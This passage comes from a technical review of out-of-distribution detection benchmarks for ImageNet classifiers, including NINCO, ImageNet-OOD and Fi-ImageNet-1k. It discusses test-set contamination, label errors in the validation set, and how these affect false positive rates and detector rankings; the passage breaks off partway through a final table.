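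The spread also makes the average a less certain estimate of how a detector performs on novel classes in general, because for that purpose NINCO is closer to a sample of 64 classes than to one of 5,879 images. If the images were independent draws, a pooled rate of 16.9% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1 percentage point, but that margin only covers the choice of images, with the 64 classes held fixed. If the class rates had a standard deviation of 24 points, the mean would have a standard error of $24/\sqrt{64} = 3$ points, and a different random choice of classes could easily move it by 6 points.

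### What the errors reveal

The table shows false positive rates from the 2023 paper for two classifiers. The ViT is the higher-resolution version, pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Classifier | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 85.9% |

Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis nearly halves the ViT's errors but increases the ResNet-50's. On Places, an improvement as large as the ViT's could have come partly from rejecting images with half-hidden known objects. If NINCO's images were checked thoroughly, the improvement there can't be explained this way. The results therefore show that how well a feature-based score works depends heavily on the network that produces the features.

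NINCO later helped two of its authors find out why. The Mahalanobis score is

$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ the mean for known class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix that describes how features vary around their class means. Using one $\Sigma$ for all classes assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared a SwinV2 transformer, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, with a ViT at 84.5%. With the Mahalanobis score, the SwinV2 had a false positive rate of 58.2% on NINCO and the ViT only 31.3%, even though the SwinV2 is the better classifier.

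The assumption held fairly well for the ViT and badly for the SwinV2. A measure of how far the variances of individual classes depart from the shared variance was 0.05 for the ViT and 0.26 for the SwinV2. The lengths of the SwinV2's feature vectors also varied much more than they should have, and they strongly influenced the detection score. Images with short feature vectors tended to pass as ID whether or not they showed a known object, and a large fraction of the NINCO images had fairly short vectors. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them.

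The proposed remedy, Mahalanobis++, removes these differences in length before fitting the means and the covariance. This lowered the SwinV2's variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and left the ViT's at 0.05. With a large ConvNeXt V2, Mahalanobis++ reached a false positive rate of 18.4% on NINCO. The same investigation would have been harder to interpret on a heavily contaminated set, because many of the acceptances would have been correct.

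Errors on NINCO concentrate in a few classes. In the 2023 breakdown by class, the false positive rate was 98% for the Galápagos fur seal and 84% for donuts. Fur seals resemble sea lions and donuts resemble bagels, both of which are known classes. These are real errors by the paper's definition, because neither object belongs to the known class it resembles.

The fur seal leaves some room for doubt, because ImageNet's training images for "sea lion" may include fur seals. Both animals have external ears, so the feature that separates elephant seals from sea lions doesn't separate these two. If ImageNet's labellers approved some fur seals as sea lions, the classifier learned that fur seals belong to the class, and accepting one is partly a failure of the training labels. Ruling this out would require looking through the "sea lion" training images, since inspecting NINCO can't show what they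 contain.

These two classes contribute $(98 + 84)/64 \approx 2.8$ points to the mean. That is more than the 1.6-point lead of a ConvNeXt over the nearest CLIP transformer with MSP, so adding or removing a couple of difficult classes could change which classifier ranks first.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide some evidence that the difficulty does not come from unclear pictures. They tested eight models that match images with text, scoring each image by the share of its similarity that falls on the names of known classes rather than on a list of other names. On average, the models accepted about 41% of NINCO images as known classes with the best automatically generated lists, but 5.3% when the list contained the names of NINCO's own classes. No real user would have that second list, but the result suggests that the novel objects are plainly visible and that the models can distinguish them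 when given the right names.

### How hard NINCO is compared with other clean images

Seven of the eleven older test sets look harder than NINCO for EVA02-L. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the model on each cleaned subset separately, most of that apparent difficulty disappeared. Each column of the table gives the lowest false positive rate among their 21 detectors, so the detector may differ between columns.

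| Test set | All images | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| NINCO | – | 16.9% |

Only SSB-hard and ImageNet-1K-OOD remain harder than NINCO. The cleaned subsets are small. Species has only 172 images, which gives its result a margin of error of about 5 points, so it might be as hard as NINCO. But much of the difficulty of Places and SSB-easy clearly came from contamination. A researcher who chose them over NINCO for their higher error rates would have chosen easier OOD images.

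Results on NINCO also still vary by classifier. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, the rates with each classifier's best detector range from 16.9% for EVA02-L to 59.4% for a ResNet-50.

### Synthetic unit tests

The release also includes 17 "unit tests", each with 400 computer-generated images that contain no objects. The name comes from software development, where a unit test checks that a small piece of a program works. A detector for photographs of animals and household objects should reject a plain black rectangle, and checking this requires no judgement about what the image contains.

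Some detectors that do well on NINCO fail these tests. Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis detectors often accept black or single-colour images. They explain that an image with almost no variation produces weak activations and hence a short feature vector, which these detectors tend to accept. They also attribute the SwinV2's errors on photographs to short feature vectors. Mahalanobis++ improved detection of these artificial images as well.

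The unit tests are a useful supplement because an average over photographs would not expose this failure. They can't replace the photographs, because a detector that rejects a black rectangle may still be unable to tell a fur seal from a sea lion.

### How far to trust the set

NINCO has 64 hand-picked classes. More than half come from a single collection of wildlife photographs, and many of the others are foods. As a result, NINCO tests confusion between similar animals much more thoroughly than confusion between similar tools or machines. Clearly defined classes were also easier to include than vague ones. A detector's average score on NINCO therefore reflects a particular mix of novel classes, and using it to predict how the detector will do in a factory or on a road would be risky.

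Yang and colleagues object that NINCO has few images and classes, and that it uses sources other than ImageNet, which could introduce a covariate shift that detectors exploit. Rabinowitz and colleagues also mention its size, but they acknowledge its extensive measures against contamination and use it in their main comparison.

Displaying the ViT's predictions could have introduced a subtler bias. Any known objects left in NINCO are probably ones that this ViT tends to miss, which would put a classifier that recognizes them at a disadvantage.

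The number of such objects still in NINCO is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a recount or a list of known objects left in it, but this is only weak evidence that few remain, because later users mostly rely on the original inspection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, calls NINCO reliable because its authors inspected each sample by hand. If NINCO had the same 4.9% contamination rate as OpenImage-O, another hand-screened set, it would have about 290 contaminated images.

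Someone could do a partial recount quickly by looking through the about 990 NINCO images that EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ accepts, alongside EVA02-L's predictions. Any known objects that EVA02-L recognises but the ViT missed should mostly be among these images.

An overlooked known object can change the gap between two detectors by at most the weight of its own image, so small gaps are more at risk than large ones. The ViT's 24.4-point improvement from MSP to Mahalanobis could be spurious only if at least 24.4% of NINCO, weighted by class, were contaminated, which is hard to believe after an inspection of every image. But in the worst case, about 94 contaminated images spread evenly over the classes could account for the ConvNeXt's 1.6-point lead.

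## ImageNet-OOD: cleaning by class, and whether newer detectors still win

Nearly all of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might reject them for their appearance rather than their classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD because of this concern, which they also have about OpenImage-O, the other hand-screened set.

Appearance alone can have a large effect on detection scores. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) tested how well MSP separates several image sets from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The AUROC was 80.7% for ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of known classes, and 80.2% for NINCO, which shows unknown classes. For ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs of the known classes, it was 58.7%, compared with 50% for chance.

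Researchers can keep appearance constant by splitting ImageNet-1K's labels into known and unknown ones, as *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does. Yang and colleagues instead took new classes from ImageNet-21K, which was also the source for SSB and COOD. Those two datasets were heavily contaminated, so most of Yang and colleagues' work was cleaning.

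### How the classes were chosen

Yang and colleagues started from Ridnik and colleagues' reduced version of ImageNet-21K. They removed the known classes, all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet, and everything under "organism", where WordNet's links are least reliable. This left 5,074 classes.

Comparing each of these classes with all 1,000 known classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so the authors compared a candidate only with known classes that have the same direct parent. For the known class "microwave", whose parent is "kitchen appliance", the candidates include "oven", "hot plate" and "coffee maker". In total, there were 2,874 candidates in 13,831 pairs. They looked at example images to decide whether a person could tell the two classes in a pair apart. They spent 20 hours selecting classes, which is about 5 seconds per pair if that time covered all the pairs.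 They chose 1,000 classes and took 50 random images from each.

Another filter removed classes that fit a broader reading of the known ones. A classifier that knows only "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a known kind of thing with an unfamiliar appearance. To exclude such cases, Yang and colleagues found the common ancestor of every pair of known classes, widened each known class to the level just below one of these ancestors, and dropped the candidates that fell inside a widened class.

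Finally, they spent six hours reviewing the 1,000 images closest to the ImageNet-1K validation images in a ResNet-50's feature space. They deleted some images and some whole classes, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

### How this check compares with inspecting every image

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image, whereas the final review of ImageNet-OOD covered about 3% as many images as the finished set contains. If each class started with 50 images, the 637 surviving classes had 31,850, so the review deleted only 43 individual images from them.

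The class comparison relies on classes in different parts of the WordNet tree being easy to tell apart. At least one class, "aqualung", got through despite its overlap with "scuba diver" and was caught only in the final review. That review works best when the whole picture resembles a known class. A small known object in the background may not bring an image close enough to the validation images to be among the 1,000.

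Some names in the published class list suggest that known objects remain:

- **"Fishbowl"** is on the list, and "goldfish" is a known class.
- **"Bird feeder"** is on the list, and several common garden birds, such as the goldfinch, are known classes.
- **"Tank engine"** is on the list, although a tank engine is a kind of steam locomotive, which is a known class.

Yang and colleagues don't estimate how many such images are left. The list doesn't quite match the described procedure, since it includes "nurse", "astronaut" and "onion", which are all organisms in WordNet. But it has no animals, so ImageNet-OOD can't show whether a detector confuses a fur seal with a sea lion.

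ImageNet-OOD has ten times as many classes as NINCO, so the standard error of a mean over classes would be about a third as large. ImageNet-OOD is therefore better for measuring small average differences between detectors, provided few known objects remain. NINCO is better for studying individual mistakes, because someone has checked each of its images.

### Thirteen networks on two test sets

Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC, with the difference from MSP in brackets. ASH-B discards most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest before computing a score. Max-Cosine is a version of the highest logit that ignores vector lengths.

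| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Highest logit | 87.9% (+3.3) | 80.5% (+0.7) |
| Energy | 87.6% (+3.0) | 79.9% (+0.1) |
| ViM | 88.9% (+4.3) | 79.8% (0.0) |
| ASH-B | 90.1% (+5.5) | 79.5% (−0.3) |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% (+1.2) | 80.7% (+0.9) |
| ReAct | 82.7% (−1.9) | 63.4% (−16.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% (−8.6) | 64.8% (−15.0) |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% (−8.6) | 59.3% (−20.5) |

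On OpenImage-O, five of the eight alternatives beat MSP, ASH-B by a wide margin. On ImageNet-OOD, none of them beats it by as much as one point. In a separate test with one ResNet-50, the lead of OpenMax (Bendale and Boult's replacement for the softmax) shrank from 3.4 points to 1.0.

These results also qualify a finding in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that the highest logit and Energy still looked promising on large test sets. That study represented new classes with SSB, which had not been hand-cleaned in this way.

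### Contamination is a poor explanation for the lost gains

It would be natural to suppose that the newer scores looked good on OpenImage-O because of contamination, and that cleaning exposed them. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in only 4.9% of OpenImage-O, which is too few. If a score leads MSP by $\Delta U$ on clean images and by $\Delta V$ on contaminated ones, its measured lead is

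$$(1-p)\,\Delta U + p\,\Delta V.$$

If ASH-B's true lead on clean images is −0.3 points, as on ImageNet-OOD, a measured lead of 5.5 points with $p = 0.049$ would require a $\Delta V$ of 118 points. This is impossible because AUROC only runs from 0 to 100%. ViM would require a $\Delta V$ of 88 points, so ID images would have to outscore contaminated ones at least 88% of the time with ViM and at most 12% of the time with MSP.

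The cleaned sample of OpenImage-O supports the same conclusion. Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests included BiT-s, a ResNet variant trained only on ImageNet-1K. On the whole sample, its false positive rate was 71.8% with MSP and 44.5% with ViM. On the clean images, the rates were 72.8% and 42.4%, so removing the images with known-class objects slightly increased ViM's advantage.

Known objects left in ImageNet-OOD could also hide a real improvement, because a better detector should accept them, but there would have to be many of them. If ASH-B led MSP by 5.5 points on clean images and 10% of ImageNet-OOD were contaminated, ASH-B would have to trail MSP by more than 50 points on the contaminated images to end up at −0.3 overall. With 40% contamination, it would have to trail by 9 points. Contamination is therefore a plausible cause only if ImageNet-OOD is about as contaminated as the older sets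 from the same source.

### How well covariate shift explains them

Yang and colleagues attribute the lost gains to covariate shift. Among the images on which the scores disagreed most, ViM tended to reject pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures that look like text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more such pictures than ImageNet-OOD. Images chosen for disagreement can't show how common this pattern is, but the BiT-s results fit it. On the clean images from Textures, ViM had a false positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 71.9% for MSP. On NINCO, which has few texture-like pictures, the rates were 73.5% and 78.8%.

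In a more systematic experiment, Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, sorting images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a network that had never trained on ImageNet. They computed a ResNet-50's AUROC for each group. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct rejected renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new ones. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

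Rejecting a rendition may be sensible if the classifier would have mislabelled it, so Yang and colleagues also tested the scores on only the images that the classifier labelled correctly. They set each score's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many of the correctly labelled images it also rejected.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 61% |
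| ViM | 22% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 80% |

Among images that the classifier labeled correctly, ViM rejects only slightly more ordinary photographs than MSP does, but it rejects over two thirds of renditions.

They also tested seven scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so AUROC should be near 0.5 for any test set. But the detectors tended to reject blurred ImageNet images and accept noisy ones. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC stayed near 0.5, which suggests that its images resemble ImageNet-1K's in basic visual properties.

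This test shows that the scores can respond to appearance, but not that they did so on OpenImage-O. The untrained networks tended to accept ImageNet-R, whereas trained ones tend to reject it, so the bias doesn't carry over directly to trained networks. Yang and colleagues didn't report the test for OpenImage-O or NINCO. If AUROC were also near 0.5 on those datasets, their explanation would look weaker.

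The new classes themselves may account for some of the difference. Most of the ImageNet-OOD classes have a known class as a sibling in WordNet, and MSP's own AUROC is 4.8 points lower there than on OpenImage-O. The newer scores might simply help less when new classes are close to known ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives this some support. On subsets of ImageNet-21K graded by both kinds of shift, detectors did best when the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. Most gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest semantic shift and the largest. If covariate shift generally helped detectors, they should have done better where it was large. (Known objects may have lowered the scores at the smallest semantic shifts, as they do in other selections from ImageNet-21K.)

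Covariate shift can still help some scores on some test sets, such as ViM on pictures that look like textures. Covariate shift explains the lost gains much better than contamination does, but Yang and colleagues' experiments don't separate its effect from that of the new classes' difficulty.

### Why NINCO seems to give a different answer

Replacing MSP with Mahalanobis nearly halved a ViT's false positives on NINCO, but lowered the average AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by 15 points. The two tests differ mainly in their networks, since the ViT had trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K and none of the 13 convolutional networks tested on ImageNet-OOD had. For a plain ResNet-50, the NINCO results look much more like those on ImageNet-OOD.

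| Score | ImageNet-OOD, average of 13 networks | NINCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Highest logit | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 76.3% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 64.6% |

The same pattern appears across Bitterwolf and colleagues' other networks. For the nine that trained on ImageNet-21K first, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis lowers the false positive rate on NINCO by an average of 6.9 points, and switching to ViM lowers it by 10.0. For the twelve that trained only on ImageNet-1K, the average reductions are about 0 points with Mahalanobis and 1.1 with ViM.

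Pretraining isn't the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis beats MSP on AUROC for nine of the twelve networks without pretraining, by roughly 3 to 7 points. The exceptions, ResNet-50, BiT-s and EfficientNet-B0, are the least accurate of the twelve. Yang and colleagues mostly used older convolutional networks like these, so their result may not hold for newer designs.

Yang and colleagues also didn't test relative Mahalanobis or a relative version of the cosine score, which improve on MSP fairly consistently on NINCO and reach 85.0% and 85.5% for the ResNet-50. Their evidence against ViM, ASH-B and the other scores in their table is strong, at least for such networks, but it doesn't show that no score beats MSP.

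Of NINCO's 64 classes, 55 overlap with a class in ImageNet-21K, so pretrained networks could do well on NINCO because they have already seen most of its classes. To check this, Bitterwolf and colleagues separated the results for the overlapping classes from those for the other nine. Using Mahalanobis instead of MSP lowered the ViT's false positive rate by 24.3 points on the overlapping classes and by 24.8 on the other nine. These results give no sign that familiarity produced the gain, though nine classes are too few to settle the question.

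ImageNet-OOD can't settle this question either, because all its classes come from ImageNet-21K, and a network pretrained on that collection has probably trained on the test images. The detectors that do best on NINCO use such networks, so they are the ones ImageNet-OOD is least suited to testing.

### Counting wrong answers instead of new classes

Researchers who favour failure detection, which counts an image as OOD if the classifier mislabels it, would score all these experiments differently. They think a detector should stop wrong answers, so it should reject even a photo of a known dog breed if the classifier predicts the wrong breed.

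By this standard, MSP beat every other score in all five of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. With ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, against 84.8% for Max-Cosine, 84.1% for the highest logit and 82.5% for ViM. The highest logit had slightly outperformed MSP at detecting new classes. ImageNet-OOD images count as OOD under both definitions, so the change in ranking must come from the ID images.

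Yang and colleagues confirmed this by splitting the ID images according to whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new classes is a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

| Comparison | MSP | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled ID images against ImageNet-OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% |
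| Wrongly labelled ID images against ImageNet-OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly labelled ID images against wrongly labelled ones | 86.4% | 77.7% |

With an accuracy of 76%, typical of a standard ResNet-50, this gives 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for the highest logit. The whole improvement comes from images the model misclassifies, which are accepted more often when the highest logit is used. This is a defect if the goal is to avoid wrong answers, but a small benefit if the goal is to collect examples of new classes, because a dog assigned the wrong breed is still not a new class.

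Contamination is still a problem in failure detection, which requires deciding whether the classifier's answer is right. Yang and colleagues count every answer on a new-class image as wrong by definition. If a classifier correctly names the goldfish in a picture from the class "fishbowl", the evaluation counts the answer as a failure and penalizes a detector that accepts it.

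## Errors on the other side: unknown objects in the ImageNet validation set

The 95% threshold is based on the assumption that all 50,000 in-distribution images, which come from the ImageNet-1K validation set, show a known class. At least 655 apparently don't, and the real number is probably higher.

### How many validation labels are wrong

ImageNet's makers thought mistakes were rare. Several workers voted on each candidate image, and it was included only if it won a convincing majority. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 images from the ImageNet challenge's test set by hand and found 5 errors, or 0.3%.

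*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found far more errors in the validation set, although the organisers had split the validation and test images at random. Seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 images. They worked on groups of related classes, studied the pictures in each class before labelling any, and saw a model's top 20 predictions beside each image. The new labels, called ReImageNet, contradict about 12% of the old ones.

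| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old label right, no other known class | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Old label right, other known classes as well | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Old label wrong, one known class present | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Old label wrong, several known classes present | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No known class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

More than one known class appears in 33.3% of the images. About two thirds of the wrong labels are on images that still show some known class. These errors don't affect an ordinary OOD test, which requires only that the image be ID, but they matter in failure detection, where a wrong label can make a correct prediction count as a failure.

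The original check probably missed so many errors because it asked the easier question of whether a single proposed label fit the image. One validation image is labelled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to a non-expert. Someone who sees only the proposed label and a snake that plausibly matches it will approve the label, and a majority vote doesn't help if most voters would make the same mistake. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already criticised judging one label in isolation, and had its annotators compare several candidate labels at once.

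Estimates of how many images show no known class vary. Volkov and colleagues found that 6.3% of the validation images have no label in the 2020 project's data. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier reannotation of 625 classes by the same group, reports a figure of 4.3%.

The annotation rules affect the 3.8% figure in both directions. The annotators labelled only objects that stand out on first viewing, so an image whose one known object is tiny could end up in the "no known class" group. But they also preferred to redefine a class rather than discard its pictures. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear" as a spike of grain, but the class mostly contains pictures of corn, so they adapted the definition to the pictures. NINCO's makers used dictionary meanings instead, so they could classify the same image differently.

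### Whether the errors pass into OOD test sets

Volkov and colleagues also estimated the errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and CounterAnimal. All six are meant to show known classes, so none is an OOD set in the sense used here, though some, such as ImageNet-R, are used in tests of covariate shift.

The estimate relies on GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which both models predicted the same class and counted how often that class differed from the label. It differed for 2% to 5% of these images with the corrected ImageNet labels, depending on the classes, and for 5% to 15% in the derived sets. They attribute the excess to wrong labels, which gives about 2,860 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch alone.

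They call these numbers lower bounds, but that holds only if the two models make no more shared mistakes on the derived sets than on ImageNet itself. This assumption is doubtful for sketches, which may well be harder to recognise than photographs, and even more doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers picked images that a classifier got wrong.

This estimate doesn't cover the OOD sets built from ImageNet-21K. Their labels come from the same voting process, so they probably contain similar errors, such as violins in the viola class. All the ImageNet tests also use the same validation images, regardless of their OOD images.

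### Turning the errors into a test set

Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same research group in Prague, realised that a mislabelled validation image can be used as an OOD image. They started from 2,597 images to which the ReImageNet annotators had assigned no known class. The annotators had marked 474 of these "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 "uncertain", without saying what the images showed.

Two new annotators judged every image independently, with five kinds of evidence in front of them:

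- a description by GPT-5.4, which could name a known class or anything else;
- the results of a reverse image search;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image;
- the known classes to which the ReImageNet annotators had often moved images with the same original label.

One of the images shows a Denison barb, a small fish, under the label "electric ray". Before accepting it as out-of-distribution (OOD), the two annotators had to compare it with the known classes it resembles and with those that people confuse with electric rays. They could call an image OOD only if they could name the object and saw no known object anywhere in the picture. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

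| Verdict | Marked "no ImageNet-1k class" | Marked "uncertain" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 205 (43.2%) | 450 (21.2%) | 655 |
| Contains a known class | 197 (41.6%) | 765 (36.0%) | 962 |
| Ambiguous | 72 (15.2%) | 908 (42.8%) | 980 |
| All | 474 | 2,123 | 2,597 |

The 655 OOD images make up Fi-ImageNet-1k and cover 522 novel classes. In 358 of them, the original label names a close relative of the object, such as "weasel" for a tayra or "French horn" for a concert tuba. Some labels are stranger, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

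The 41.6% figure shows how hard it is to establish that something is absent. Trained annotators had judged that 474 images contained none of the 1,000 classes, and the second team found one in 197 of them. Some of these may be due to the second team's stricter rule, which counted objects anywhere in the image. But the figure isn't an error rate for hand-checked sets like NINCO. Validation images are in ImageNet because people thought they showed a known class, and those people were usually right, so "none" is an unlikely answer before anyone rechecks the image. NINCO's candidates, by contrast, came from classes chosen to be novel.

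These counts are hard to reconcile with the 1,886 images, or 3.8%, that supposedly show no known class. The dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, gives 4.7%, or about 2,350 images, and describes this group as containing only images on which the annotators were confident. Yet Rozumnyi and colleagues received just 474 such images. Either the 1,886 include many doubtful cases, or the papers used different versions of labels that the annotators were still revising. Neither paper explains the difference.

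The later verdicts give a better idea of the range. Returning the 962 images with a known class leaves 1,635, or 3.3% of the validation set. Only 655 of these (1.3%) are certified OOD. If the ambiguous images split in the same proportions as the resolved ones with the same mark, about 370 of them would also be OOD, bringing the total to roughly 2%. That is a guess, because some ambiguous images are corrupted or show no clear object, so they may not split the same way. The 1.3% is a reasonable minimum if the verdicts are right, and 3.8% is probably too high.

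### What this does to the threshold

The usual threshold accepts 47,500 of the 50,000 ID images and rejects the 2,500 with the lowest scores. Suppose 1,886 of the images are really OOD and the detector ranks all of them at the bottom. The detector then rejects only 614 of the 48,114 images that do show a known class, so it accepts 98.7% of them instead of 95%. If only the 655 certified images are OOD, it accepts 96.3% of the known-class images.

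Either way, the threshold is too low, and the detector accepts more OOD test images as ID. Its false positive rate rises because it correctly gave low scores to the mislabelled ID images. Contamination on the OOD side has a similar effect.

These two percentages are upper limits, because a real detector won't rank every mislabelled image at the bottom. If $q$ is the share of ID-labelled images that are really OOD and $G$ the share of those that the detector accepts, the share of true ID images it accepts is

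$$T = \frac{0.95 - qG}{1-q}.$$

When $G$ is 95%, the detector treats the mislabelled images like any others and $T$ is 95%, as intended.

| Share of ID images that are really OOD | Detector rejects them all | Detector accepts 65% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| 3.8% | 98.7% | 96.2% |

The last column is more realistic. EVA02-L with its best detector accepts 65.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images and would accept slightly more at the looser threshold, so the true figure for those 655 images is just under 95.4%. Nobody has measured $G$ for the ambiguous images, some of which are too degraded to judge and may get very low scores.

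How much this raises the false positive rate depends on how many ID and OOD images score close to the threshold. As a rough guide, if both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with a true FPR@95 of 16.9% would have a measured value of about 18% at $T = 95.4\%$, 21% at 96.3%, and 36% at 98.7%. The extreme case would be serious, but the likely one is small compared with the distortion on a set like Places.

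The effect on rankings should also be small. EVA02-L's 21 detectors accept between 65% and 87% of the certified images, so $T$ is between about 95.1% and 95.4% for all of them. A true AUROC of 0.95 would also fall only to about 0.93, even if 3.8% of the ID images were OOD and scored no higher than the test set's OOD images.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved a closely related result for outlier detection in general in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, and measured its effect in experiments. They used CIFAR-10 for the reference images and six other image sets for the outliers, and set the threshold to reject 3% of the reference images. When outliers made up 3% of the reference set, the detector rejected only 1.9% of genuine CIFAR-10 images. Removing those outliers from the reference set let it catch 23.5% more of the outliers in the test.

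ImageNet tests should be less sensitive to hidden outliers than the CIFAR-10 tests, because they reject 5% of the reference images rather than 3%, which leaves more room for such outliers, and because several of the CIFAR-10 tests used outliers as obvious as pictures of digits. Bashari and colleagues also tried deleting the lowest-scoring reference images without looking at them. This overcorrected because some of the deleted images were genuine, and the detector then rejected 4.3% of the genuine images instead of 3%.

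Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid most of the problem by leaving out the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones, so their thresholds come from the other 48,365. They don't report the same detectors' scores with all 50,000. Some of the ambiguous images probably do show a known class in a form that is hard to recognise, so leaving them out makes the threshold somewhat stricter than it should be.

The images with several known classes could also affect the threshold, even though they are properly ID. If a classifier divides its probability evenly between two visible classes, MSP is at most 50%. With three, it is at most 33%, which is below the 38% threshold of the ViT that recognised the oranges behind the flying fox. In ReImageNet, 16% of the images have at least three labels. Classifiers often assign most of their probability to one object, so this may not happen often, but when it does, the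 low MSP has nothing to do with unfamiliar objects.

### How hard the new images are

Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the other cleaned sets. Each entry below is the lowest false positive rate among the 21 detectors.

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 24.2% | 33.5% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% |
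| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers, and none had an error rate below 64.4%. They highlight that EVA02-L's error rate is 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. That ratio reflects EVA02-L's performance as much as the images, since it is only 1.35 for the ResNet-50. Stronger classifiers have done much better on NINCO, but those improvements mostly don't carry over to these images.

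EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K, so familiarity may explain some of its success on ImageNet-OOD, where it does almost as well as on NINCO. DINOv3-7B learned its features without labels, and its error rate on ImageNet-OOD is more than twice its rate on NINCO. Comparing two models can't prove that familiarity helped EVA02-L, but it is a reason to doubt that EVA02-L's 18.8% shows how hard ImageNet-OOD is for classifiers in general.

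With 655 images, a rate of 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points. That is precise enough to show that the set is harder than NINCO, but not to separate EVA02-L from DINOv3-7B or to pick the best detector. The choice of detector also makes a modest difference. Plain MSP gives EVA02-L a rate of 70.5%, 5.5 points worse than the best detector. Better classifiers still help somewhat. The correlation between accuracy on the reannotated labels and the false positive rate was −0.61, and in all seven pairs of models that differed in whether they were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the pretrained model did better, by 4.7 points on average.

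By AUROC, the two sets are about equally hard for EVA02-L, at 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3% on ImageNet-1K-OOD, but its false positive rates are far apart, at 65.0% and 48.2%. Contamination probably explains much of this discrepancy between the metrics. About a third of ImageNet-1K-OOD images contain known objects, and many of these score as high as any ID image, which pulls AUROC down sharply, while many of the remaining images are easy to reject. The Fi-ImageNet-1k images seem more uniformly difficult, with most scoring lower than a typical ID image but not low enough to fall below the threshold.

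Models that match images with text did somewhat better, but only if they were given names for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried eight of these models on NINCO. With only the 1,000 known names, the best of the eight had a false positive rate of 71.8%. The table shows the rates with other names added.

| Names added | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
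| 5,000 WordNet terms far from the known classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
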